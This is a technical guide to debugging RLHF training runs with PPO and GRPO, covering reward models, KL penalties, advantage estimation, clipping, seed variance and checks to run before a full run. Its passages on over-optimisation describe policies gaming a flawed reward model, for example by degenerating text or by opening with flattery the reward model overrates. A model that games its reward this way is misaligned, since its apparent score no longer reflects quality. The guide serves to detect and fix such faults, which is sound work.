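# Debugging RLHF training runs: telling reward-model errors, PPO misconfiguration and unstable policy updates apart

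## How an RLHF run works and what can fail in it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It is used for qualities such as clarity or helpfulness, which people recognise but struggle to write down as a rule. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gave the method its standard form. Labellers compared model outputs, and their preferences became the reward signal for fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.

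Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three stages. Engineers first train a language model to follow instructions by having it imitate good examples. They then collect comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and fit a reward model to those choices. In the last stage, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Debugging an RLHF run mostly means debugging this last stage, although the fault may come from the second.

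### The four models

A PPO run keeps four networks in memory. All of them read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Model | What it produces | Does it change during the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The responses, with a probability for each token | Yes |
| Reference model | Probabilities for the same tokens from a copy of the starting policy | No |
| Reward model | One score for each finished response | No |
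| Value model (critic) | At each token, a prediction of the reward still to come | Yes |

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt an early OpenAI system for summarising Reddit posts, and all four of their models derive from one fine-tuned model. Using four models takes a lot of memory. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, estimates that the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model in 16-bit precision take up about 14 GB, or 56 GB for all four models, before counting gradients and optimiser state.

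The reward model and the value model are easy to confuse because both turn text into a number. The reward model is trained on human comparisons before the run and scores complete responses. The value model predicts the reward the current policy will earn by finishing a partial response, so its targets change whenever the policy changes. Huang and colleagues start the value model from the reward model's weights, which gives it sensible predictions early on. Lambert warns that if the value model starts out poorly, the first advantages are noisy and early training can be chaotic.

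### Where the score comes from

The reward model learns from pairs. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, its loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training pushes the scores apart in the direction the labellers picked.

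This formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so a raw score of 1.8 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of ordinary responses. Huang and colleagues shift their scores so that the human-written reference summaries average zero. They also read the score only at the end-of-text token, because the loss never trained the model's output anywhere else. A response that reaches the length limit without that token has no meaningful score, so researchers in this line of work usually assign it a fixed score of −1.

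### One batch through the loop

Huang and colleagues' run goes through about 2,000 batches of 512 prompts. For each batch, the policy generates a response to every prompt drawn from a dataset. A rollout is a response together with the probability that the policy gave each of its tokens. The reward model scores the responses, the reference model computes its own probabilities for the same tokens, and the value model makes its prediction at each token. The training program stores all of this and keeps it fixed while it updates the policy and the value model several times on that batch. It then discards the rollouts and sends the new weights to the software that samples responses, and the next batch starts with new prompts.

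The score does not go into the update as it stands. A policy that chased it freely could drift into text unlike anything the labellers compared, so the program subtracts a penalty for distance from the reference model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how much one probability distribution differs from another. With a coefficient of 0.05, a response with a score of 1.8 and a KL of 12 nats gets a penalty of 0.05 × 12 = 0.6, so its penalised reward is 1.2. A response with a score of 2.6 and a KL of 40 nats has a penalised reward of only 0.6, so training would favour the first response.

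In practice, the program estimates the KL from the sampled tokens by subtracting each token's log-probability under the reference model from its log-probability under the policy. PPO applies the penalty at each token and adds the reward model's score at the last one. Suppose the response above had just three tokens, which contributed 2, 4 and 6 nats. Their rewards would be −0.1, −0.2 and 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5, which sum to the same 1.2.

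### From rewards to advantages

Almost all of the reward arrives at the end, yet PPO needs to know which tokens to make more likely. The value model bridges the gap. Write $V(s_t)$ for its prediction just before token $t$, where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the response so far, and $r_t$ for the reward at that token. The error in one step of prediction is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

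and generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the errors from token $t$ onward with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}$$

The result is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the token turned out than the value model expected. The discount $\gamma$ is nearly always 1 in RLHF, since the reward belongs to the whole response. The other parameter, $\lambda$, sets how much the estimate relies on the value model. At $\lambda = 1$ the advantage is the reward collected from that point on minus the value model's prediction, and this estimate is noisy. At $\lambda = 0$ it depends on a single step and inherits the value model's errors. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for $\lambda$.

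In the three-token example, suppose the value model predicts 1.0, 0.8 and 1.3 before the three tokens. The errors are then −0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the advantages are about 0.17, 0.49 and 0.20, so training will raise the probability of all three tokens. With $\lambda = 0$, the first advantage would be −0.3, and training would lower the first token's probability, although the response, score and penalty are the same. A bad value model or a poor choice of $\lambda$ can therefore reverse the direction of a token's update even when the reward is correct.

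Many implementations then whiten the advantages, rescaling them to zero mean and unit variance across the batch. After whitening, a positive advantage means only that the token did better than the batch average, even if the whole batch was poor.

### The PPO update

Sampling responses is slow, so PPO takes several update steps from each batch. After the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the rollouts, and the algorithm has to account for the difference. It uses the importance ratio $\rho_t$, the probability of a sampled token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

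$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2, so that the clipped ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, motivates the clip by the danger of excessively large updates when nothing restrains the ratio. Taking the smaller of the two terms makes the objective a pessimistic estimate of the gain. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as a cheap approximation to a trust region, a zone around the old policy within which an update is safe to take.

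The second token of the example has an advantage of 0.49. If its probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.26, the ratio is 1.3 and the objective is capped at 1.2 × 0.49. Raising the probability further doesn't increase the objective, so the gradient from this token is zero. For a token with a negative advantage, the gradient is zero when the ratio is below 0.8. In all other cases, clipping leaves the gradient unchanged.

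PPO's clip doesn't guarantee that a token's probability ratio stays within the clip range. It removes the gradient that would push the ratio further out but doesn't pull the ratio back, and because all tokens share the same weights, updates for other tokens can move it well outside the range. The clip also sets no upper limit on the ratio when a token's advantage is negative. If such a token has become five times as likely as it was at sampling, PPO uses the unclipped term because it is smaller, and the token has five times its original weight in the gradient. Lambert notes that a single token with a large ratio can dominate an update on long responses or with large sparse models.

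At the first step on each batch, the current policy and the policy that generated the batch should be identical, so every ratio should equal 1. If a run takes only one step per batch, clipping has no effect and PPO reduces to an ordinary policy gradient. Clipping can take effect when the batch is split into minibatches, because the policy has already changed by the second one. Huang and colleagues make four passes over each batch.

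The value model learns in the same steps. Its target at each token is the advantage plus its own old prediction, which for the first token of the example is about 1.0 + 0.17 = 1.17. The loss is the squared difference between its current prediction and that target. The program usually multiplies this loss by a weight and adds it to the policy loss. Huang and colleagues set the weight at 0.1, while Lambert gives 0.5 to 1.0 as typical, which suggests that such settings have no firm standard values.

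After the updates, the new weights go back to the sampler. In the simplest design, sampling and training alternate on the same machines. Larger systems run them at the same time on separate groups of processors and copy the weights across at intervals. This keeps the hardware busy, but some rollouts then come from a policy one or more updates old, a lag called staleness. Lambert considers a small amount of staleness usually harmless. The two groups also tend to run different software, which can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights, a discrepancy called training-inference mismatch.

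### GRPO and verifiable rewards

Much recent work replaces parts of this loop. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Lambert traces to DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath paper, drops the value model and GAE. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token of that response as its advantage. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that group. GRPO also usually puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Separately, some runs use verifiable rewards, which replace the reward model with a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs unit tests. Many of these runs also switch off the KL penalty altogether. A GRPO run with verifiable rewards still has the sampling, the importance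 ratio, the clip, the reuse of batches and the transfer of weights, so evidence about those parts applies reasonably well to RLHF. It provides little evidence about a learned reward model or a value model, because it has neither.

### Three classes of fault, and bugs

In a reward-model error, the score does not track quality. The optimiser may work as designed and the reward curve may look excellent while the responses get worse, which is called over-optimisation. Huang and colleagues saw this with their smallest models, which had 1 billion parameters. Two runs ended with a KL of about 50 and 85 nats and a higher penalised reward than the others. At a KL coefficient of 0.05, the penalties were only about 2.5 and 4.25 points, and the reward model's scores more than offset them. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.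 The policy had started running whole sentences together without spaces. The same judge had agreed with the 1-billion-parameter reward model on only about 40% of comparisons, against 73% and 77% for the two larger reward models, so there was reason to suspect the scores before PPO began. The KL coefficient could also be blamed, since a larger one might have kept the policy among texts that the reward model could grade.

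A misconfiguration is a fault of that second kind, in which the algorithm runs as written but with unsuitable settings. These settings include $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon$ from the formulas above, as well as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over each batch. Lambert lists typical ranges, such as 0.01 to 0.1 for the KL coefficient and 2 to 6 passes, but cautions that they are illustrations, not defaults. The right value depends on the other parts of the run. For example, a KL coefficient of 0.05 subtracts 0.05 points of score for each nat of divergence, but the size of a point varies between reward models. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation of the scores was 1.36 for the middle-sized reward model and 1.91 for the largest. Relative to that spread, the same coefficient penalized divergence about 40% more with the middle-sized model than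 with the largest.

In an update instability, the applied policy update differs from the intended one or grows out of control. The intended update follows the gradient of the clipped objective, computed on rollouts with known sampling probabilities. If the stored probabilities are wrong, or a few extreme ratios dominate the gradient, the policy moves in a different direction. The damaged policy then generates the next batch of rollouts, which the value model also has to learn from, so a small error can compound. A misconfiguration, such as a learning rate that is far too high, can also cause an instability. Lambert reports that Tülu 3, an open recipe for training chat models, used four PPO passes per batch at 8 and 70 billion parameters but cut them to one at 405 billion to keep training stable. When a setting causes the instability, it helps to call the fault a misconfiguration, because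 the setting needs repair.

Implementation bugs are a fourth possibility, and they can produce the same symptoms as the other three. Lambert considers silent bugs the hardest to deal with, because training runs normally but the model learns the wrong thing. In one of his examples, the code places the reward at the last position in a padded row instead of at the last token of the response. The response's tokens may then never be credited with the score, which makes the reward model look useless. If the code compares the old probabilities with themselves instead of with the new ones, the ratio stays near 1 and clipping never takes effect, much as it would if the learning rate were too low. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, gives the same token a different probability on each pass. Huang and colleagues disable it because the ratios otherwise start away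 from 1, which would look like an unstable update. Lambert's rough sign that a setup is broken and not just weak is a drop of 10 to 20 points in a single job on knowledge tests such as MMLU, where this kind of training normally hardly changes scores.

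## Why the same symptom can have different causes

Suppose that during a run the average reward-model score climbs from 1.0 to 2.5, while the share of comparisons in which people prefer the policy's answer to the reference model's falls from 60% to 45%. The first step is to rule out chance. With 100 comparisons at each checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so a 15-point fall could be partly luck. With 400 comparisons it is about 3.5 points, and the fall is hard to dismiss as chance. A real fall could come from reward-model errors, PPO misconfiguration, unstable policy updates or a bug.

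| Possible cause | What would have had to happen | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model error | The reward model gives points for something people don't value, such as length, and the policy learned to supply it | Given an early and a late answer to the same prompt, the reward model prefers the late one and people prefer the early one, even at a small KL |
| Misconfiguration | The reward model ranks answers well near the reference model, but a low KL coefficient let the policy move too far away | Score and win rate rose together up to some KL and then parted |
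| Update instability | Oversized or misdirected updates moved the policy into unusual text that the reward model overrates | KL or the importance ratios jumped before the win rate fell |
| Bug | The score and the win rate describe different text, for example because people judged answers to differently formatted prompts | The reward model shows no rise when it rescores the exact answers people judged |

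A reward-model error and a low KL coefficient can produce the same symptom because any learned reward model fails if the policy moves far enough from the reference model. The two causes differ mainly in how early the failure starts. If people already prefer the reference model's answers at a KL of 3 nats, a larger coefficient can't help much. If the policy's win rate peaks at 65% around 10 nats and drops to 45% at 40 nats, raising the coefficient is the easier fix, although a better reward model might also work. Unstable updates alone are unlikely to make the reward score rise while answers get worse. Random damage to a policy usually lowers the score too, so the score can rise only if the reward model also overrates the damaged text.

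Over-optimisation alone doesn't explain a score that climbs for several hundred steps and then crashes, because a frozen reward model keeps giving high scores to the text it overrates. A reward-model error can bring the score down only in combination with another factor, such as the length limit in the first row below.

| Possible cause | What would have had to happen | Observation that would support it |
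|---|---|---|
| Reward-model error | The reward model favours long answers, and the policy lengthens them until many hit the length limit and receive the fixed score of −1 | The share of answers at the length limit rises just before the crash |
| Misconfiguration | The learning rate is too high for the staleness of the rollouts or the number of passes over each batch | A lower rate prevents the crash for the whole planned run |
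| Update instability | Wrong stored probabilities or a few extreme ratios steer the updates until the text degenerates | Ratios differ from 1 at the first step on a fresh batch, and removing the training-inference mismatch prevents the crash |
| Bug | A restart restored the policy but not the optimiser's state | The crash follows the restart and doesn't occur in an uninterrupted run |

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) produced crashes of this kind with a verifiable reward. They trained Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on math problems and varied the learning rate and the number of updates between weight transfers to the sampler. With a transfer every 32 updates, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ led to a crash at update 32. Cutting the rate to 10⁻⁷ only delayed the crash to update 320. At 8 × 10⁻⁸, the larger model ran for about 1,400 updates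 without crashing. An engineer who watched only the first 200 updates at 10⁻⁷ would have wrongly concluded that the lower rate had fixed the problem.

The results also show why asking which setting was at fault can be pointless. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, runs with a transfer every 8 updates stayed stable and runs with a transfer every 16 crashed. The product of the learning rate and the staleness, measured as the number of updates between transfers, separated the stable runs from the crashing ones, so a team could repair a crashing run by reducing either. The same interaction occurs in RLHF runs with stale rollouts, although the threshold will depend on the model and setup.

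Rising KL and a stalled reward can also have more than one cause. In *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) catalogued faults from large training runs on Huawei's Ascend processors and listed rising KL as a typical sign of poor optimisation settings. But KL also rose when they changed no settings and only lowered the numerical precision of one step in computing the rollouts' token probabilities. In a second experiment, the reward stopped improving when they switched off the policy's updates. A learning rate near zero or a reward model that gave every answer the same score would have the same effect. Both experiments used GRPO with verifiable rewards, but the planted faults were in code that RLHF runs also use.

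### How one fault produces another

Faulty policy updates can cause reward-model errors by moving the policy away from the responses the reward model was trained on. Training on comparisons constrains the reward model's scores only for responses like those in the comparisons. At a KL of 12 nats, a typical response from the policy is about e¹², or 160,000, times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. At 50 nats, where one of Huang and colleagues' failed runs ended, the factor is about 5 × 10²¹. If the comparisons used responses from the reference model, they would almost certainly include none of the responses typical of that policy.

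A few oversized updates can quickly move the policy to responses that the reward model scores wrongly. An engineer who then tests the reward model on current responses will find real errors and may spend weeks collecting new comparisons, although the policy would never have reached those responses if the updates had worked. Checking whether the jump in KL came before or after the first wrongly scored responses helps to avoid this mistake.

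A large KL doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. Small differences add up over the tokens of a long answer, so a large KL may reflect many small changes of wording. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of spreading each response's score over its sentences and tokens, training a 9-billion-parameter model with PPO and a learned reward model. Of the variants plotted, the paper's own method ended with both the highest KL and the highest reward. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred that method's answers to those of standard RLHF in 53% of comparisons, preferred standard RLHF in 36.5%, and called 10.5% ties.

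Reward faults can also destabilise the updates. For example, a batch of 512 responses might have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, except for one response that the reward model wrongly scores at 30. Whitening these scores, with one value per response, gives that response an advantage of about 18 and shrinks the spread of the other 511 by 40%. PPO's clip offers little protection because it limits the probability ratio, not the size of the advantage.

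Smaller errors can have a similar effect when the training program assigns credit too finely. Chen and colleagues tried aggressive learning rates and KL settings with the same reward model, and found that a variant that only redistributed credit among tokens was more prone to early instability than one that allocated credit to whole sentences. A team with an unstable token-level run could therefore lower the learning rate or switch to sentence-level credit, and whichever setting it changed first would look like the cause. Chen and colleagues were testing their own method, so an independent replication would be valuable.

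The value model provides a third link between faults. If it starts from the reward model's weights, as in Huang and colleagues' runs, it inherits the reward model's errors. Suppose the reward model adds 2 points to any answer that opens with flattery. A value model with the same weights may predict 2 points more as soon as the flattering words appear. With $\lambda$ near 0, that jump gives the words a positive advantage before the final score arrives. With $\lambda = 1$, the inflated final score does the same. The value loss stays low throughout because the value model predicts the faulty reward accurately. If a team then replaces the reward model with a better one but keeps the old value model, the old bias can persist until the value model learns to predict the new rewards.

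A setting that worked well can become unsuitable when the network changes. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, used PPO to train small networks that control simulated robots. On a hopping task, a policy network with two layers of 64 units earned an average return of 2,790. With layers of 400 and 300 units and the other settings at their defaults, the average return was 61. The KL of individual updates was on average 33.5 times higher with the larger network, and the researchers suggest that such a network may need a different clipping range or learning rate.

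### How normalisation and clipping hide faults

PPO code usually contains safeguards that keep extreme values out of the update. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) lists nine details in OpenAI's standard PPO code that the original description of PPO barely mentioned or left out. The code divides rewards by a running standard deviation, clips them to a range such as −10 to 10, and shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds 0.5. All three can make a run look healthier without fixing the underlying fault.

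Normalisation gives every batch the same mean and spread, so plots of normalised rewards look normal even when the raw scores have doubled or a single outlier dominates them. GRPO hides even more because it normalises within each group of responses. If seven of eight responses have the same score and the eighth scores higher, its advantage is about 2.6 whether it leads by 0.01 points or by 1,000. A meaningless difference gets the same weight as a large one, and the advantages don't reveal when a score is wildly wrong.

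Reward clipping can reduce a spurious score of 40 to 10, but that may still be the best score in the batch, in which case the policy still learns to repeat the response. Gradient clipping shortens the update without changing its direction. Clipping a gradient of length 50 to 0.5 shrinks every token's contribution a hundredfold, including the useful ones. If one token with an extreme ratio supplied most of the gradient, the clipped update still mostly follows that token. Wang and colleagues list inadequate gradient clipping among the causes of instability, and tightening it may well stop a crash. But the token's ratio is still wrong, and only the gradient's length before clipping would show it.

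Averages can also hide faults. Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO agents on a simulated humanoid and recorded how far each update moved the policy. The mean KL between successive policies stayed small, but the largest importance ratio was consistently outside the clip range. They point out that you can't tell from the final reward whether an algorithm kept its updates within a trust region.

### Why losses and single runs prove little

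In supervised training, a falling loss means progress because the data and targets stay the same, but in PPO both change with every batch. At the first step on a batch, the policy objective is the average advantage, which whitening sets to zero. The policy loss therefore starts near zero whether the answers are excellent or gibberish. The value loss can rise even in a healthy run, because rewards become harder to predict when the policy starts to vary its answers.

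Direct evidence about quality is slow to collect because people have to read the answers. If a team ran human comparisons every 500 batches in a run of 2,000, it would have four measurements after the start, and a drop in quality between two of them could have begun at any of 500 batches. An automatic judge can evaluate the model between those measurements, but it is another model with its own errors.

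Two runs may differ clearly only because they used different random seeds. The seed is the number that fixes choices such as the order of the prompts and the sampling of tokens. Before RLHF was common, Henderson and colleagues ran trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, ten times on a simulated running task and changed only the seed. They split the runs into two sets of five, and the sets' average curves differed significantly (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). This one split shows that seeds can produce a false difference, but not how often they do. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every deep reinforcement-learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

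The choice of code mattered too. In Henderson and colleagues' tests on the same running task, three implementations of TRPO with networks of the same size earned average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. To find the source of such gaps, Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO and TRPO with and without the extra details from OpenAI's PPO code, using at least 80 agents for each estimate. On the hopping task, the details raised PPO's return from 2,142 to 2,513 and TRPO's from 2,043 to 2,466. Switching between PPO and TRPO with the details held fixed changed the return by at most about 100. Anyone comparing standard PPO, which includes the details, with standard TRPO, which doesn't, would have credited PPO's clipping with a gain that came mostly from those details. These results come from small networks and simulated robots, but an RLHF team can make the same mistake when it changes its training library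 and its algorithm together.

Recent studies disagree about how much the random seed matters when training language models. In *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles with a verifiable reward. Four GRPO runs that differed only in their seed ended at 43.2%, 47.0%, 7.7% and 7.7% accuracy. If a setup fails on half its seeds, a fix that does nothing will appear to work in half of single-run tests. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes 8-billion-parameter agents that also either collapse or escape depending on the seed. It suggests that training has two end states, but treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on six samples.

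Changing the random seed can also reverse a comparison between rewards. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained three seeds with a reward for accuracy and three with a reward for faithfulness. One behavioural measure was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for the accuracy reward and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 for the faithfulness reward. With one run of each, either reward could have scored higher.

In other setups, the seed barely affects the results. In *WinDOM* (2026), three GRPO runs that trained a model to locate items on a screen finished within 0.9 percentage points of each other. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations over three seeds of about 0.5 points or less for a 32-billion-parameter coding model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. Song and colleagues repeated four crashing configurations with three seeds each, and each configuration crashed at the same recorded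 point across its three seeds, although they could time crashes only to the nearest 32 updates.

Different starting models may explain part of the disagreement. The *WinDOM* runs began from a checkpoint that already had some skill at the task, whereas Pant and colleagues began from a general chat model and sampled only four answers per puzzle. If such a model solves 5% of puzzles, all four answers fail 81% of the time and the group provides no learning signal, so early luck could determine whether the model starts to learn. Learned reward models rarely give exact ties, which should make this problem less common in RLHF. Sampling luck still affects an RLHF run, because each batch changes the policy that generates the next one. These studies mostly used programmatic rewards, so the normal spread between RLHF seeds remains uncertain.

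A diagnostic based on one failed run can fail on others, as an example from outside language modelling shows. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained a model to predict the course of a moon-landing game and used its predictions to plan the lander's moves. They ran the same code with eight seeds, and planning collapsed in five of the runs even as validation loss kept improving. One seed collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another. In an earlier version of the paper, they had studied a single collapsing run and proposed choosing checkpoints using a diagnostic that had a correlation of −0.71 with planning performance. In later runs the correlation ranged from −0.71 to +0.79, and they withdrew the claim. They then screened 108 other candidate statistics, and none predicted collapse reliably.

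## Checks to make before a full run

An engineer can predict the exact values of several quantities on the first batch of a run without knowing anything about the task. The policy hasn't learned anything yet, so a wrong value almost always comes from a problem in the code. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for its TRL training library recommends starting from a working example, changing one part at a time and debugging with a small model, because a large one can take hours or days to show any improvement. A small model is enough for most of the checks below.

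| Check, in order | Expected value | Likely bug if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the reference model before the first update | 0 | The two models have different weights, dropout is on, or only one of them uses the sampling temperature |
| Importance ratios on the first minibatch | All 1, so the clip fraction is 0 | The stored probabilities come from other weights, another temperature or the wrong tokens |
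| Loss on prompt and padding tokens | Exactly 0 | The mask covers the wrong tokens |
| Position of the reward model's score | The end-of-text token | The program reads the score from the wrong token or credits it to the wrong one |
| Sampler's token probabilities after a weight transfer | Equal to the trainer's new ones, up to small numerical differences | The transfer failed, or the sampler loaded an old copy |
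| Success rate on a task with a known answer | Rises towards a value computed beforehand | A sign is wrong, or parts that work separately don't work together |

### Token probabilities on the first batch

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both should give every token the same log-probability. An engineer should check the difference on individual tokens as well as the average difference, because positive and negative errors can cancel. Rounding leaves small differences if the two models run at different numerical precision. A common cause of larger differences is a mismatch in sampling temperature, a number that divides a model's raw outputs before they become probabilities. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, avoided this problem by building the division into the starting model, so the policy and the reference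 model shared it. All later sampling and training ran at a temperature of 1.

A KL of zero doesn't rule out a fault that both models share. Prompts in a batch differ in length, so the program adds padding tokens to the left of the shorter ones. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code, they matched its raw outputs by padding on the left and passing in the correct position of each token. If the program counts padding as text, both models get the wrong positions for short prompts and the KL is still zero. To check for this, an engineer can compute the log-probabilities of a response to a short prompt, first alone and then in a batch with a much longer prompt. The two results should match except for rounding error.

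A temperature mismatch between the sampler and the trainer is easy to see in the importance ratios on the first minibatch, which should all be 1. If the trainer gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 at a temperature of 1, a sampler running at 0.7 gives them about 0.88 and 0.12. The ratios are then 0.91 and 1.65, and the second is far outside PPO's usual clipping range before the first update.

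This check also depends on where the stored probabilities came from. Some systems keep the sampler's own values. In others, the trainer recomputes them just before the first update, so the ratios equal 1 even if the sampler ran with the wrong weights. Comparing the sampler's probabilities directly with the trainer's is therefore worthwhile. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, did this for a sampler that used 4-bit weights to save time, and 18.6% of the tokens had ratios outside 0.8 to 1.2. The compressed sampler was also about 5% slower. The book records one practitioner's runs with verifiable rewards on one or a few processors, but RLHF runs use the same kinds of sampling software.

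If the ratios on the same batch are still exactly 1 after one optimiser step, the learning rate may be zero or the code may be comparing the stored probabilities with themselves.

### Masks and the end-of-text token

Only tokens that the policy generated should enter the loss. The program multiplies the loss at each token by a mask, which is 1 for response tokens and 0 elsewhere. Printing a few responses beside their masks is a quick check. A stricter check is to compute the gradient of the policy loss with respect to the model's output at each position. The output at each position predicts the next token, so the gradient should be zero at every prompt position except the last, which predicts the first token of the response.

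Verma lists a masking fault in veRL, another training library. When a response had no end-of-text token, the code treated the padding after it as part of the response. If such a response stopped after 300 tokens and the maximum was 1,000, 700 padding tokens would enter the loss, the KL, the advantage estimates and their normalisation. Verma considers this the most dangerous of the veRL faults because training continues without an error message. The mask check should therefore include at least one response without an end-of-text token.

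Verma's fix excludes padding from the mask by token ID, which also excludes the real end-of-text token if the two share an ID. Hugging Face recommends sharing the ID, since most models of this kind have no padding token. Huang and colleagues advise against it because code that masks padding during supervised fine-tuning would also mask the real end-of-text token, and the model wouldn't learn to stop. Sharing is safe if the mask uses response length instead of token IDs. Lambert accepts including or excluding the end-of-text token, as long as the code is consistent, but excluding it gives the policy no direct training on when to stop.

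Reading the reward model's output at any token other than the end-of-text token can change the score a lot. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the output was 0.65 at the end-of-text token, 0.24 one token earlier and −4.63 four tokens earlier. To check that the PPO program reads the score correctly, an engineer can score some responses from the reward model's validation set with both the PPO program and the reward model's own evaluation code. Huang and colleagues found that padding on the left instead of the right changed their largest reward model's average score by only about 0.0005. A difference of 0.1 between the two programs' average scores therefore needs another explanation, such as a prompt template that differs from the one used in training.

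The program then has to assign the score to the right token. On the first batch all KL penalties are zero, so before any normalisation each response should have only one nonzero reward, at its last token. If the reward model was normalised to mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the starting model, as Ziegler and colleagues did, 512 first-batch scores should average within about 0.1 of zero.

The fixed score for responses without an end-of-text token, usually −1, must be lower than the scores of ordinary finished responses. In two of Huang and colleagues' examples, the largest reward model gave −3.4 and −4.0 to finished summaries from the 1-billion-parameter model before PPO. With scores like those, a fixed score of −1 would train the policy not to finish its responses.

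### Weight transfers and other silent faults

After each round of updates, the sampler should hold the trainer's new weights. A normal step may change the probabilities too little to distinguish from rounding error, so a test run can take one large step, transfer the weights and compute the log-probabilities of a fixed text in both the trainer and the sampler. The sampler's values should match the trainer's new ones.

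Verma describes two failures of this transfer. One combination of veRL and vLLM, a popular sampling program, produced gibberish after the first transfer, which anyone reading the responses would notice. The other fault gave no warning. TRL can put vLLM to sleep during updates to free memory, and in some versions vLLM woke up without the new weights, so the reward never moved. If the trainer recomputes the stored probabilities, the ratios look normal too, even though every response comes from the starting policy. Verma gives the libraries' issue numbers for both faults, so teams can check whether their versions are affected.

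Two more bugs in Verma's catalogue are easy to test for. In one, the sampler silently set the temperature to 0 when it generated a single response per prompt, so the policy stopped exploring. This would hurt PPO more than GRPO, because PPO often uses one response per prompt. Sampling the same prompt several times should give different responses. In the other, the scoring function returned nothing and the trainer recorded a score of 0. A reward-model server that times out could cause the same error in RLHF, and a 0 is hard to spot when ordinary scores average 0. The program should stop if a score is missing.

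Logging an identifier for each prompt would show whether the same prompts are being loaded repeatedly. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) examines 308 fixed bugs in three frameworks that spread training over many processors. One of them caused this repetition while the program otherwise ran normally. Huang and colleagues had 116,722 prompts and used each one once before reshuffling, so with batches of 512 no prompt should repeat in the first 227 batches. Yu and colleagues also found that nearly every type of root cause could lead to any of the four most common symptoms, which is a good reason to test components directly instead of guessing from the symptom. Their sample contains only bugs that someone reported and fixed, so it probably understates how common silent faults are.

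An unexpected loss value can come from the choice of averaging method. Verma lists a GRPO loss in TRL that was nonzero, even with no KL penalty and only one pass over each batch, because the loss was averaged over all tokens in the batch. If a 300-token response has an advantage of +1 and a 100-token response has −1, the average advantage is 0 over responses but 0.5 over tokens. Verma calls the token average length-biased. Lambert points out that averaging within each response first is also biased, because each token of a short response then gets a larger gradient. Libraries have different defaults, so the expected first loss depends on which average the program uses.

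### When the estimated KL turns negative

KL divergence is never negative, but the usual estimate averages $\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over sampled tokens, and this difference is negative for any token that the policy has made less likely. If the sampler draws tokens from the policy's full distribution, the average over a batch should be at least zero, apart from noise. A persistently negative average means that the sampler draws from a different distribution or that the code subtracts the log-probabilities in the wrong order.

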